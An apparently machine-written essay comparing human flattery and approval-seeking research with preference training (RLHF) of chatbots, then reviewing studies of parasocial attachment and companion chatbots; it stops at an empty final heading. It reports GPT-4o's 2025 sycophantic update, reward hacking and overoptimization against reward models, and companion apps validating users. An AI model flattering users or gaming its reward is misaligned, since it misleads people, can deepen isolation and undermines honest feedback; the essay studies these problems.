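# Human social instincts as exploitable proxies, and what they imply for AI trained on human preferences

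## The question and the terms it needs

Most people want others to like them and think well of them. This desire starts early and does a lot of good, since someone who cares about a neighbour's opinion has a reason to treat the neighbour decently. Flatterers and advertisers can also exploit it. Human approval shapes AI chatbots in a loosely similar way. Developers train them partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, so their manners are largely those that people have approved of. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems from doing harm, disagree about how much we can learn about AI from the human case.

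A man trying on a jacket in a shop is delighted when the salesman admires his taste. He half suspects the salesman says this to everybody, but he buys the jacket anyway. On the way home he finds a stranger's wallet on the pavement and returns it with the cash still in it, although nobody saw him pick it up.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that validated nearly anything a user wrote. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". *Lecture 9* of Nathan Lambert's course on training language models traces the behaviour to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other training signals. Praise scored well, so training produced more of it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

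Approval went wrong in both stories, though the man received the flattery and the chatbot dispensed it.

### Two conclusions from the same facts

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on a stand-in, such as the approval of people who rate its answers. A common worry is that a capable enough system will find ways to earn approval without deserving it. Human development looks like a counterexample, because children also grow up seeking an imperfect stand-in, the approval of the people around them, and most become fairly kind adults.

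One response accepts the counterexample. Exploitable drives may still produce good character, because a person can come to care about returning wallets even if their sense of approval can be fooled. If so, the contrast between human upbringing and AI training is weaker than pessimists claim. The AI researcher Alex Turner defends a view of this sort in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He writes that "Robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", where robust grading means a scoring scheme that can't be tricked.

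The rival response is that human kindness and AI helpfulness both rest on a proxy that holds only under mild pressure. The salesman, for example, wanted to sell one jacket and thought about it for perhaps ten seconds, and nobody has spent years searching for the exact words that would make this particular man keep the wallet. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave "fragile" its current use in this debate in 2009, with examples of slightly altered human values that lead to undesirable worlds. He wrote about values themselves, while the worry here is about the approval that people and machines learn from. In both cases, a small error may do little harm until something optimizes hard against it.

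Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, describes a disagreement about future AI in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Some researchers expect powerful future AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly. Their critics point out that people and today's chatbots don't behave that way. Byrnes expects ruthless AIs, but he grants that his side needs to explain why people aren't always ruthless. He also thinks that chatbots get their abilities, and much of their decent conduct, from imitating people. If he is right about that, a polite chatbot is weak evidence that training on approval produces good character, because the politeness may have come from imitation.

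### Proxies and social drives

A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use exam scores as a proxy for education, and most of us use praise as a proxy for merit. A proxy is exploitable (much of the AI literature says "hackable") when someone can raise it without raising what it stands for. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith gives the examples of a liar who wins admiration for adventures he never had and a woman who is complimented on her complexion when she is wearing heavy makeup.

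An exploitable proxy can be fairly harmless. Proxy failure here means that pushing the proxy higher harms the real goal. A teacher who spends a week on old exam papers will raise her pupils' scores and probably does them little harm. If she then drops laboratory work to make room for more old papers, scores may rise again while her pupils end up knowing less science. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which uses it more widely, for any case in which rewarding an imperfect measure makes it a worse guide to the goal. Many people know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. John and colleagues qualify this by noting that the failure is often only partial. A proxy may still be useful even when everybody games it a little.

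The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the AI version, the proxy gap, as r\* − r̃, where r\* is how good an answer really is by the developers' standards and r̃ is the score used in training. The gap does harm when it changes the ranking of answers. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high still identifies the hottest day of the year, but a score that ranks a flattering answer above a correct one trains the model toward the worse answer.

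People care about approval because of their social drives, which are innate tendencies to find certain social events rewarding. Byrnes treats these drives as part of the brain's reward function, which also makes pain bad and food good when one is hungry. He calls two of them Sympathy Reward (pleasure at a friend's pleasure) and Approval Reward (pleasure at a friend's good opinion of oneself).

Smith saw the problem. Nature gave people "an original desire to please", he wrote, but that desire alone would only have made them wish to *appear* fit for society. To care about really being fit, they also needed a desire to deserve approval, even if they never received it. The man with the wallet seems to have this second desire, and where he got it matters to the dispute. *Love Redirected* (2017), an article on Smith's moral psychology, argues that people start to love praiseworthiness when they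 redirect their love of praise from other people to an "impartial spectator" inside themselves. On that account, good character develops from an exploitable drive. Smith himself is more guarded, and says that the love of praiseworthiness does not derive *altogether* from the love of praise.

### How preference training works

Preference training means training an AI on human judgments of which answers are better. Paul Christiano and colleagues presented an influential early version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). It was meant for tasks like getting a robot to scramble an egg, where a person can judge the result but would struggle to write a formula for it. Scoring everything the robot tries would take a person far too long, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So the researchers trained a separate model to predict the person's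 judgments and used its predictions as the scores. When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers start from a model that can already answer questions, and they collect many thousands of human comparisons between replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another opens with sympathy and then offers similar advice more gently. A human rater reads both and picks the better one.

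Next they fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the standard design, only the differences between these numbers matter. If answer A scores *d* points above answer B, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. They adjust the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices. Lambert describes a reward model's accuracy as a proxy for a proxy. The number stands in for the raters' choices, which stand in for quality.

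The developers then train the chatbot itself, which at this stage is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule for choosing answers. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times without a person reading the answers.

Finally, the developers limit the policy's drift. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the policy for moving away from it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual formula:

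total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The developers choose λ, and a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. This limit applies alongside the scoring throughout training.

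A toy case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the limit matters. A model can give three answers to a question. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives each of the two better answers 49 percent of the time and the worst one 2 percent of the time. The reward model mixes true quality with some irrelevant feature that the worst answer happens to have in abundance, and its scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Among the answers the starting model usually gives, the score is a good guide. But the top score belongs to the worst answer. Working out the best policy under the formula above, for several values of λ, gives these averages:

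| Limit on drift | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| λ = 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No limit (λ = 0) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With a fairly tight limit, training mostly shifts the model from the middling answer to the good one, and quality improves. When the limit is loose, training shifts the model toward the rare bad answer, and quality falls even though the score keeps rising from row to row of the table. Researchers call this overoptimization when it happens in preference training, and experiments on real language models have produced the same rise and fall in quality.

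By 2026, human comparisons are only one part of the training process, and much of the feedback comes from other AI models. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more and the price of an AI judgment at under a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a set of principles and a model uses them to criticize and compare answers. Developers also use rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, one item might require exactly five. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Written principles make it easier to state what developers want, but a judge still has to apply them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased. Consistency is useful, but a policy can learn to exploit a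 consistent error more easily than a random one.

### Raters and learners

Approval has a giver and a receiver, and arguments that compare people with AI often confuse the two. A person is in the rater role when others try to win their approval, as the man in the clothes shop was. A person is in the learner role when approval shapes their own conduct, as when a small child is warmly thanked for sharing a toy and shares more readily the next day. During AI training, the reward model is in the rater role and the policy is in the learner role.

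Being easy to fool as a rater does not by itself show that someone turns out badly as a learner. We could use the man's soft spot for compliments to sell him a jacket, but his honesty about wallets depends on other things, including what his parents approved of and whether they could tell honesty from a show of it. If he had noticed as a boy that his father checked only the visible part of the bedroom floor, he might well have learned to push his toys under the bed, a bad habit that would have come from his father's gullibility as a rater rather than his own.

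This changes which human cases we should compare to which machine cases. A flattering chatbot resembles a person who has learned to flatter, such as a courtier. A customer who is pleased by a salesman's compliment resembles the reward model that gave flattery a high score. Evidence that people fall for praise is therefore evidence about raters. Understanding how learners turn out requires looking at how people behave after years of depending on others' approval.

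The two roles do overlap in AI training, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the environment in which RLHF takes place as partly social, since the reward comes from human judgment or from a learned proxy for it. A rater who enjoys compliments will sometimes mark the complimentary answer as the better one. The reward model learns this pattern, and the policy is then trained against it over far more attempts than a human salesman could make. Raters' weaknesses therefore contribute to the problem in AI as well as providing an analogy for it. Using AI judges makes the human influence less direct but doesn't remove it, because people write the principles and human preferences helped to train many of the judges. The influence was much more direct with GPT-4o, where users gave thumbs-up ratings to replies to their own messages.

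## Flattery and the desire for praise

People are poor judges of compliments to themselves, as psychologists knew long before chatbots existed.

### Why praise is rewarding

People want praise partly because it is a sign of acceptance, which they need. In *The Need to Belong* (1995), the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary gathered evidence that people form bonds quickly, often with whoever is nearby, and are slow to break them even when the relationship no longer does them good. People without close bonds also tend to be less healthy and less happy. Leary and other colleagues compared self-esteem to a fuel gauge because it rises and falls with signs that others accept or reject us, and a drop prompts us to do something about it. A compliment raises self-esteem even if the person giving it would not help us when we needed it.

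Self-esteem is just as easy to lower. In *How low can you go?* (2004), Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson had volunteers play a simple on-screen game of catch in which the other two players soon stopped throwing them the ball. The volunteers reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem. It made little difference whether they thought they were playing with people or with a computer program, even though a program had no opinion of them.

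Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned the brains of 19 people while they gambled for money and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them (*Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, 2008). Winnings and favourable descriptions both raised activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, even though the researchers had invented the descriptions. This doesn't prove that a compliment feels the same as winning money, since the striatum also responds to other things, such as surprises.

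### How flattery works on its target

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines flattery as praise that someone uses to win another person's liking for personal gain. The praise may be accurate, but the motive distinguishes it from ordinary kindness. The target can't see that motive and usually has little wish to look for it. Most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds like a fair description. They also find it hard to dislike someone who admires them, and they feel slightly obliged to do that person a favour in return.

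In a 2010 study, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether spotting the motive behind flattery protects people from it. They gave 55 students a leaflet from a fictional department store, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they worked. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that the leaflet praised the reader's sense of style and that nearly everybody recognized it as flattery meant to sell clothes. The researchers recorded the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, and three days later they asked again about the store and about plans to shop there.

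The students' instant reactions were more favourable than their considered ones, and better predicted whether they said they would shop at the store or join its club. Chan and Sengupta argue that the pleasure of the compliment immediately makes the reader like the store more. The reader then notices the motive and judges the store less favourably, but this correction changes only the considered opinion and leaves the first reaction in place.

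A further experiment makes it less likely that people are simply kinder to any shop when they answer quickly. Some participants wrote about a part of their personality they would like to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery then had more effect on the quick reactions of those who had written about a fault, and less on those who had written about a strength, as we would expect if compliments work by meeting a wish to feel good about oneself. However, participants were only giving opinions of a fictional shop, and nobody spent any money.

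Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, removed the flatterer's motive by having a computer give the praise. In their experiment, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was a real assessment of their work, praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, or neutral comments. Compared with the people who got neutral comments, those who knew the praise was empty felt better, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who believed the praise.

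Fogg and Nass's experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it had about a 50% chance of missing even a large difference between sincere and empty praise. People also don't treat computers exactly as they treat one another. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, participants typed messages to a program that gave scripted replies, and those who believed that a person was replying put much more effort into building a relationship. This is compatible with Fogg and Nass's result, because enjoying a compliment takes no effort.

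Fogg and Nass's participants rated the computer and received feedback from it on their own work, so they were both raters and learners, the two roles that matter for comparisons with AI. Empty praise led them to rate the computer more highly and to overestimate how well they were doing. The second effect could do more harm over time, since people who believe their work is already good have less reason to improve it, but the experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this.

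### How large the effect is

Flattery is a form of ingratiation, which includes anything people do to be liked. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled existing research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a clearly larger one on how much they liked that person. So a boss may come to like a flatterer more without rating the flatterer's work much higher.

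*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post on Gordon's figures, reports 69 studies and an average flattery effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, an employee who flatters would come out ahead of an otherwise identical one who doesn't about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if flattery had no effect. Agreeing with the target's opinions had the next largest effect, at 0.23. Doing favours had almost no effect (0.05), and boasting did slight harm.

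Laboratory studies found much larger effects of ingratiation than studies in real settings, where the average effect was negative. One commenter on the post suggested that flattery works on strangers but not on people who know you. The post's writer replied that after Gordon accounted for how obvious the ingratiation was, the setting no longer made a significant difference. Colleagues may be better at noticing that someone is acting out of character. But a separate review of 23 studies, which the post also covers, found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and career success, close to the 0.26 for rational argument. The two results may be compatible, since people at work choose whom to flatter and when, while volunteers in experiments flatter on instruction. The correlation also doesn't show that flattery caused the success.

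### What protects the target

Onlookers notice flattery more readily than its targets do. The social psychologist Roos Vonk, in her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, explains that targets enjoy the praise and so have little motive to question it. Flatterers may not question it either, because much ingratiation is unconscious, and both people can come away thinking that they simply get on well. An onlooker gains nothing from the exchange and can more easily notice, for example, that a junior employee is praising the person who decides on promotions.

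This suspicion would protect the target if the onlooker made the decision, or if the target listened to onlookers. Usually, though, the flattered boss decides, and she has some reason to distrust onlookers' warnings. Chan and Sengupta's *Observing flattery* reports that people who watch someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment react negatively at first because they compare themselves with the recipient, though they may approve of the person who gave the compliment when they think it over. A colleague who complains about the office flatterer may therefore be partly envious, which lets the boss dismiss the complaint as nothing but envy.

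Targets of flattery can also be suspicious, sometimes excessively. Across the four experiments in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), shoppers reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted. This is in tension with the department store leaflet result, where the quick reaction was favourable. A salesperson at the till may put people on guard in a way that a leaflet does not. Being suspicious of all praise protects people from flattery, but it also leads them to dismiss honest praise. *Negative Effects of Positive Feedback* examines this problem in people in power, who hear a lot of praise from subordinates. Earlier research gave reasons to expect that they would readily accept the praise, but also that they would discount it. If they discount it, they may also come to think worse of subordinates who meant what they said.

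A flatterer also risks being disliked. In 1998, Vonk used the name "slime effect" for the strong dislike people feel for someone who is charming to superiors and nasty to subordinates. Charm toward superiors earns less credit even without the nastiness. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), Vonk asked 129 people to judge 20 kinds of behaviour, and they rated likeable acts more moderately when the recipient was the actor's superior. But people have to see both the charm and the nastiness to recognize the worst offenders, and the boss mostly sees the charm. The dislike therefore protects the flatterer's colleagues, who know to keep their distance, better than it protects the boss.

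Rewarding flattery can also hurt a leader's reputation. In seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer tended to conclude that the leader had naively fallen for it. They thought the leader less competent, felt less committed to them and considered the organization less fair. New leaders were a partial exception, since people who didn't know them sometimes took the favour as a sign of warmth. Leaders therefore have a good reason to resist flattery, but it has little influence when they are deciding whether to grant the favour, because they enjoy the compliment immediately and lose respect later, mostly without seeing it happen.

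These defences do little against a flatterer who means it. The Psychologist describes a study by James Westphal and Guy Shani of ambitious managers who were due to meet people who could help them onto another company's board. Westphal and Shani suspected that successful ingratiation depends on believing it, because a forced smile gives the pretender away. They found that managers who prepared by dwelling on what they had in common with the other person were more likely to win a recommendation. These managers were in the learner role, and the prospect of approval led them to like the person they needed to impress, which made their praise sincere but no more accurate.

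### Mandeville: virtue as the child of flattery

If the hope of approval can make a manager sincerely fond of a director, it might also make people sincerely good. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, argued something like this in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), although he took a much lower view of the result. He concluded that "the Moral Virtues are the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride." In his account, people are naturally selfish and no ruler can watch or pay them all, so clever lawgivers rewarded them with flattery, which cost nothing. The lawgivers told people that humans were far nobler than animals, then divided humanity into a low class that chased its appetites and a lofty class that mastered them for the public good. Nobody wanted to belong to the low class, so people began to restrain themselves, or at least to hide their lapses, in return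 for admiration.

Mandeville illustrates this with a small girl learning to curtsey. Her first attempts are hopeless, but the nurse cries out that she is a fine lady and curtseys better than her sister Molly. Molly, who is four years older and curtseys very well, nearly cries at the injustice until someone whispers that they are only saying it to please the baby. Mandeville admits that the praise is a pack of lies, but points out that girls who hear it learn to curtsey sooner than girls who don't.

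The nurse is teaching the child by deliberately giving her a false score. This works because the nurse knows what a good curtsey looks like and can expect more as the child improves. If the nurse were a poor judge of curtseys, the child could stop improving at the first wobble that drew applause.

David Hume, Smith's friend and fellow philosopher, objected that if people had no moral feelings to begin with, the lawgivers' talk of honourable and dishonourable conduct would have meant nothing to them. Praise can strengthen and steer a concern for conduct, but it's hard to see how praise alone could have created one.

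### Smith's reply, and how to test it

Adam Smith thought Mandeville had confused several similar motives. A vain man wants praise whether or not he has earned it. Another wants praise only for things he has really done. A third wants to deserve praise. Smith wrote that "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely". He conceded that these motives shade into one another, and thought this was why Mandeville's theory had deceived so many people.

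The experiments on flattery don't necessarily contradict Smith, who held that groundless praise gives solid satisfaction only to the vain and foolish. Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed praise they knew was groundless, but they only had to report how they felt. Someone may enjoy an undeserved compliment and still refuse an undeserved prize.

A better test would make people give something up. Suppose a team leader publicly credits an employee with an idea that came from an absent colleague, and nobody else knows. An employee who wants to deserve praise has a reason to correct the mistake, even though that means losing the credit and perhaps a bonus, while one who wants only praise has every reason to keep quiet. Smith's distinction also predicts that some people will do what they think is right even when they know others will condemn them for it, which love of praise alone cannot easily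 explain.

Good conduct without witnesses, such as returning a wallet when nobody is looking, is weaker evidence than it seems that people act well for reasons other than praise. The finder may be afraid that someone saw, or may be acting from a habit that praise built up in childhood. Mandeville also argued that people who do good in secret are still moved by pride, because they are rewarded by the pleasure of contemplating their own worth. No single act can refute this, since he can always attribute it to private pride. But his explanation still leaves a difference that matters for exploitable proxies, because a person whose private pride depends on having really returned the wallet is much harder to corrupt than one who needs an audience.

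Another approach is to let people choose their judge, since someone who wants only praise should always pick the more flattering one. In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), William Swann and colleagues let people choose between a partner who had formed a good impression of them and one who had formed a bad one. People who were kept mentally busy while choosing tended to pick the admirer. With time to think, people who had a low opinion of themselves leaned toward the critic. So people want more than praise from a judge, and as with the department store leaflet, praise has the most influence before they have had time to reflect. But the people who chose the critic wanted a judge who agreed with them, and someone with an unfairly low opinion of himself will pick an equally unfair critic. Supporting Smith's view would take evidence of people who choose an accurate judge over a flattering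 one even when the accurate judge would upset their view of themselves.

Smith drew his own evidence from the professions. He observed that poets suffer badly over their reviews and form cliques to secure good ones, while mathematicians hardly seem to care how the public receives their work. He thought this was because a mathematician can be certain a proof is right, whereas a poet can never be quite sure a poem is good and so has to rely on other people's opinions. His main example, Isaac Newton, was a poor one because Newton could hold a grudge against a critic for a long time. But the general point, that learners depend less on approval when they can check for themselves whether they deserve it, is more convincing.

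In moral matters, people often can't check whether they deserve praise, or would rather not. Smith called self-deceit "the source of half the disorders of human life", and he thought people were most partial to themselves just when they needed to be fair. People who want to deserve praise can still be wrong about what deserves it. The managers who talked themselves into liking a director could pass a test of sincerity, and an employee who has convinced himself that a colleague's idea was his own will feel no need to correct the record.

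## One-sided attachment to performers and chatbots

A flatterer has to pay some attention to the person he flatters, but people can also grow attached to someone who has never heard of them, such as a newsreader they have watched for years. More recently, they can also grow attached to a chatbot that answers whenever they write to it.

### Parasocial attachment

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term parasocial interaction in 1956, when writing about the hosts of television variety shows. According to the encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters*, they described a "seeming face-to-face relationship" between a host and the people watching at home. A parasocial attachment is the bond that can grow out of this interaction, in which a viewer feels he knows a performer who doesn't know him. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of someone who talks back to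 a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and may grieve when the anchor retires.

Performers encourage this by behaving like acquaintances. They look into the camera and say good evening, they appear at the same hour every night, and many of them mention their children or their bad backs. Another encyclopedia entry, *Parasocial interaction* (2020), lists a conversational style and programme formats that address the audience directly. Viewers know that the people on screen are not their friends, but they mostly don't bother to make the distinction while watching, as *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes, 2005) points out about fictional characters.

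The relationship lacks mutual knowledge because the newsreader doesn't know whether a particular viewer is delighted or bored. It also lacks obligation. The newsreader won't visit if the viewer falls ill, and the viewer can switch off the programme without apologising if he tires of it. Television can make viewers feel that they are among friends, which is a proxy for having friends, without giving them any.

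### Favourite programmes and loneliness

Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg proposed in *Social surrogacy* (2009) that people use television in this way when they lack company. Gabriel said in the University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) that technology can provide "the experience of belonging when no real belongingness has been experienced".

The blog post *All I need is a TV show* (2009) describes a survey and an experiment on loneliness and favourite TV programmes. The 701 students surveyed put watching a favourite programme near the top of a list of 31 solitary things to do when lonely, and said they felt less lonely while watching. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers then ran an experiment. Half the participants wrote about a fight with someone close to them, and the other half listed objects in their homes. Everyone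 then wrote about watching either a favourite programme or whatever happened to be on. As the researchers had predicted, recalling a fight led people to spend longer writing about the favourite programme.

Another experiment limited the writing to six minutes and then measured how people felt. Thinking about a favourite programme protected self-esteem and mood from the effects of recalling the fight. The effect on feelings of rejection was in the same direction but weaker. In the last study, thinking about a favourite programme made words related to rejection come to mind less readily.

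Derrick and her colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and nobody in the experiments watched television. A favourite programme is more fun than whatever is on, so some of the comfort may have come from remembering something enjoyable rather than from its characters' company. The researchers also didn't track what participants did about the fight. A student who feels better after thinking about a comedy might find it easier to ring her friend and make up, or she might no longer feel the need to.

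### Television and prejudice

Parasocial attachment can also affect how people think about others off screen. Earlier research found that people who spend time with members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against it. Schiappa and colleagues asked whether getting to know members of another group on television would have a similar effect.

They randomly divided 160 students into four groups. Two groups watched three episodes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, in which five gay men improve a straight man's clothes and home, and then rated statements about gay men. The other two rated the statements before they watched anything. To check whether answering the questions once affected later answers, the researchers had one group of each kind also rate the statements at least two weeks earlier, and they found no effect.

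On a scale where higher scores mean less prejudice, the scores of viewers who answered twice rose from 50.2 to 55.5, while the comparison group's barely changed. Among students who answered only once, viewers scored 55.9 and non-viewers 48.7, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Viewers who liked the five men and felt similar to them tended to change more. Students who already had close gay friends changed less, as we would expect if television were a substitute for contact with gay people.

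In another randomized experiment, 61 students either watched a comedy show that Eddie Izzard performed in women's clothing or heard a lecture on public speaking. Prejudice against transvestites, the study's term, fell only among those who saw the show. Changes in students' attitudes were related to changes in their factual beliefs, such as whether most transvestites are heterosexual, but had no clear relation to how much they liked Izzard. Some of the effect may therefore have come from what students learned and required little attachment to Izzard.

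Only one of the three studies used fictional characters. Students taking a course on the TV drama *Six Feet Under* watched ten episodes over five weeks, and their attitudes to gay men improved. Their attitudes to lesbians did not change significantly, which suggests that the two gay men among the main characters contributed to the improvement. The students had chosen the course and the study had no comparison group, so the evidence that fictional characters improved attitudes is weaker than the evidence for real performers.

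All three studies measured attitudes by questionnaire, with no follow-up. Students who had just watched five charming gay men could also guess why they were being asked about gay men, which may have affected their answers. Even so, the randomized results suggest that a one-sided attachment can improve people's attitudes to others. Television can probably worsen them too, since viewers could grow just as fond of a performer who taught them contempt. Schiappa and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which television increased or reduced prejudice.

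### Chatbots that reply

Unlike the newsreader, a chatbot responds to what each user writes, and many chatbots keep a record of earlier conversations. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai are built around these features. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that such apps have hundreds of millions of users. Users can become very attached. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some described something like grief, as did some ChatGPT users when they lost access to GPT-4o.

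*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
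| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the other participant did. The change for YouTube was too small to be statistically reliable. The chatbot also helped more than people had expected. The study took place in 2023 and used a version of GPT-3 that is primitive by current standards.

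The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing check question, although the results held when they included them. The third row of the table is less reliable than the others, because only 37 percent of the people in that condition believed the chatbot was human and the researchers left the rest out of the analysis. The human partner was a stranger recruited online, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

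### Trials lasting weeks

We can't infer the effects of regularly talking to chatbots from fifteen minutes of relief. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

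The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

Only the finding about conditions is experimental. Participants had to meet a minimum amount of use but chose how far to exceed it, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation. Someone whose marriage is failing may talk to ChatGPT more and see other people less without either causing the other. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't establish whether four weeks with a chatbot leaves people lonelier than four weeks without one.

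*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika every day with a control group who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the trial, reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among 183 people over 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. These last two findings are correlations. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the 15-minute experiment.

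Longer studies have had to rely on observation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is more worrying than a null result after three weeks, because a year is long enough for a friendship to lapse. But nearly two thirds of the users didn't return, and the study's statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who drops out. People who were already withdrawing from their friends may also have been more likely to keep using the app.

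### Replacing people or adding to them

An attachment to a chatbot could replace care for real people, add to it or leave it unchanged. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of replacement among the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after the four-week trial, participants said whether they would talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would talk to a human. They could say yes to both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

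These averages could reflect other events that month, but the trial assigned conversation topics at random. Among people assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3, while both shares barely changed among people assigned impersonal topics. Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters therefore changed whom people said they would turn to, but had no detectable effect on how much they socialized within the four weeks. A change in preference might take longer to affect behaviour, or might never affect it.

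The chatbot's manner may matter too. Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end of the study, though those already warming to it may have prompted more validation.

Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments that suggest why the preference shifts. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Participants rated conversations with the AI higher than those with people, but the difference was concentrated among those who had asked for an AI. Another language model judged the AI's replies about equally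 empathetic whether or not participants had asked for an AI.

Before these conversations, people expected a human listener to be much more judgmental than an AI. Those who then talked to a human found the listener far less judgmental than they had feared. Someone who always takes her problems to a chatbot never learns this and may keep avoiding people for a mistaken reason. She may also not be told when she is partly to blame for a quarrel, and advice that simply validates one side can make people less willing to apologize.

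Not every such attachment is harmful. Loneliness is useful because it prompts people to seek company. A widower who can't sleep at three in the morning has nobody to ring, and a chatbot that makes him less lonely until breakfast does him no harm. If it also makes him feel that he needn't ring his daughter after breakfast, he misses the company that loneliness would have prompted him to seek. By that standard, the trials haven't shown that chatbots harm the average user over a few weeks, but what happens to heavy users over years is still unknown.

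Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots could encourage users to contact other people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, an automated classifier found that about 23 percent of ChatGPT's text messages reminded users of the value of human connection. Preferences shifted anyway, so reminders may not be enough.

### Goodbyes

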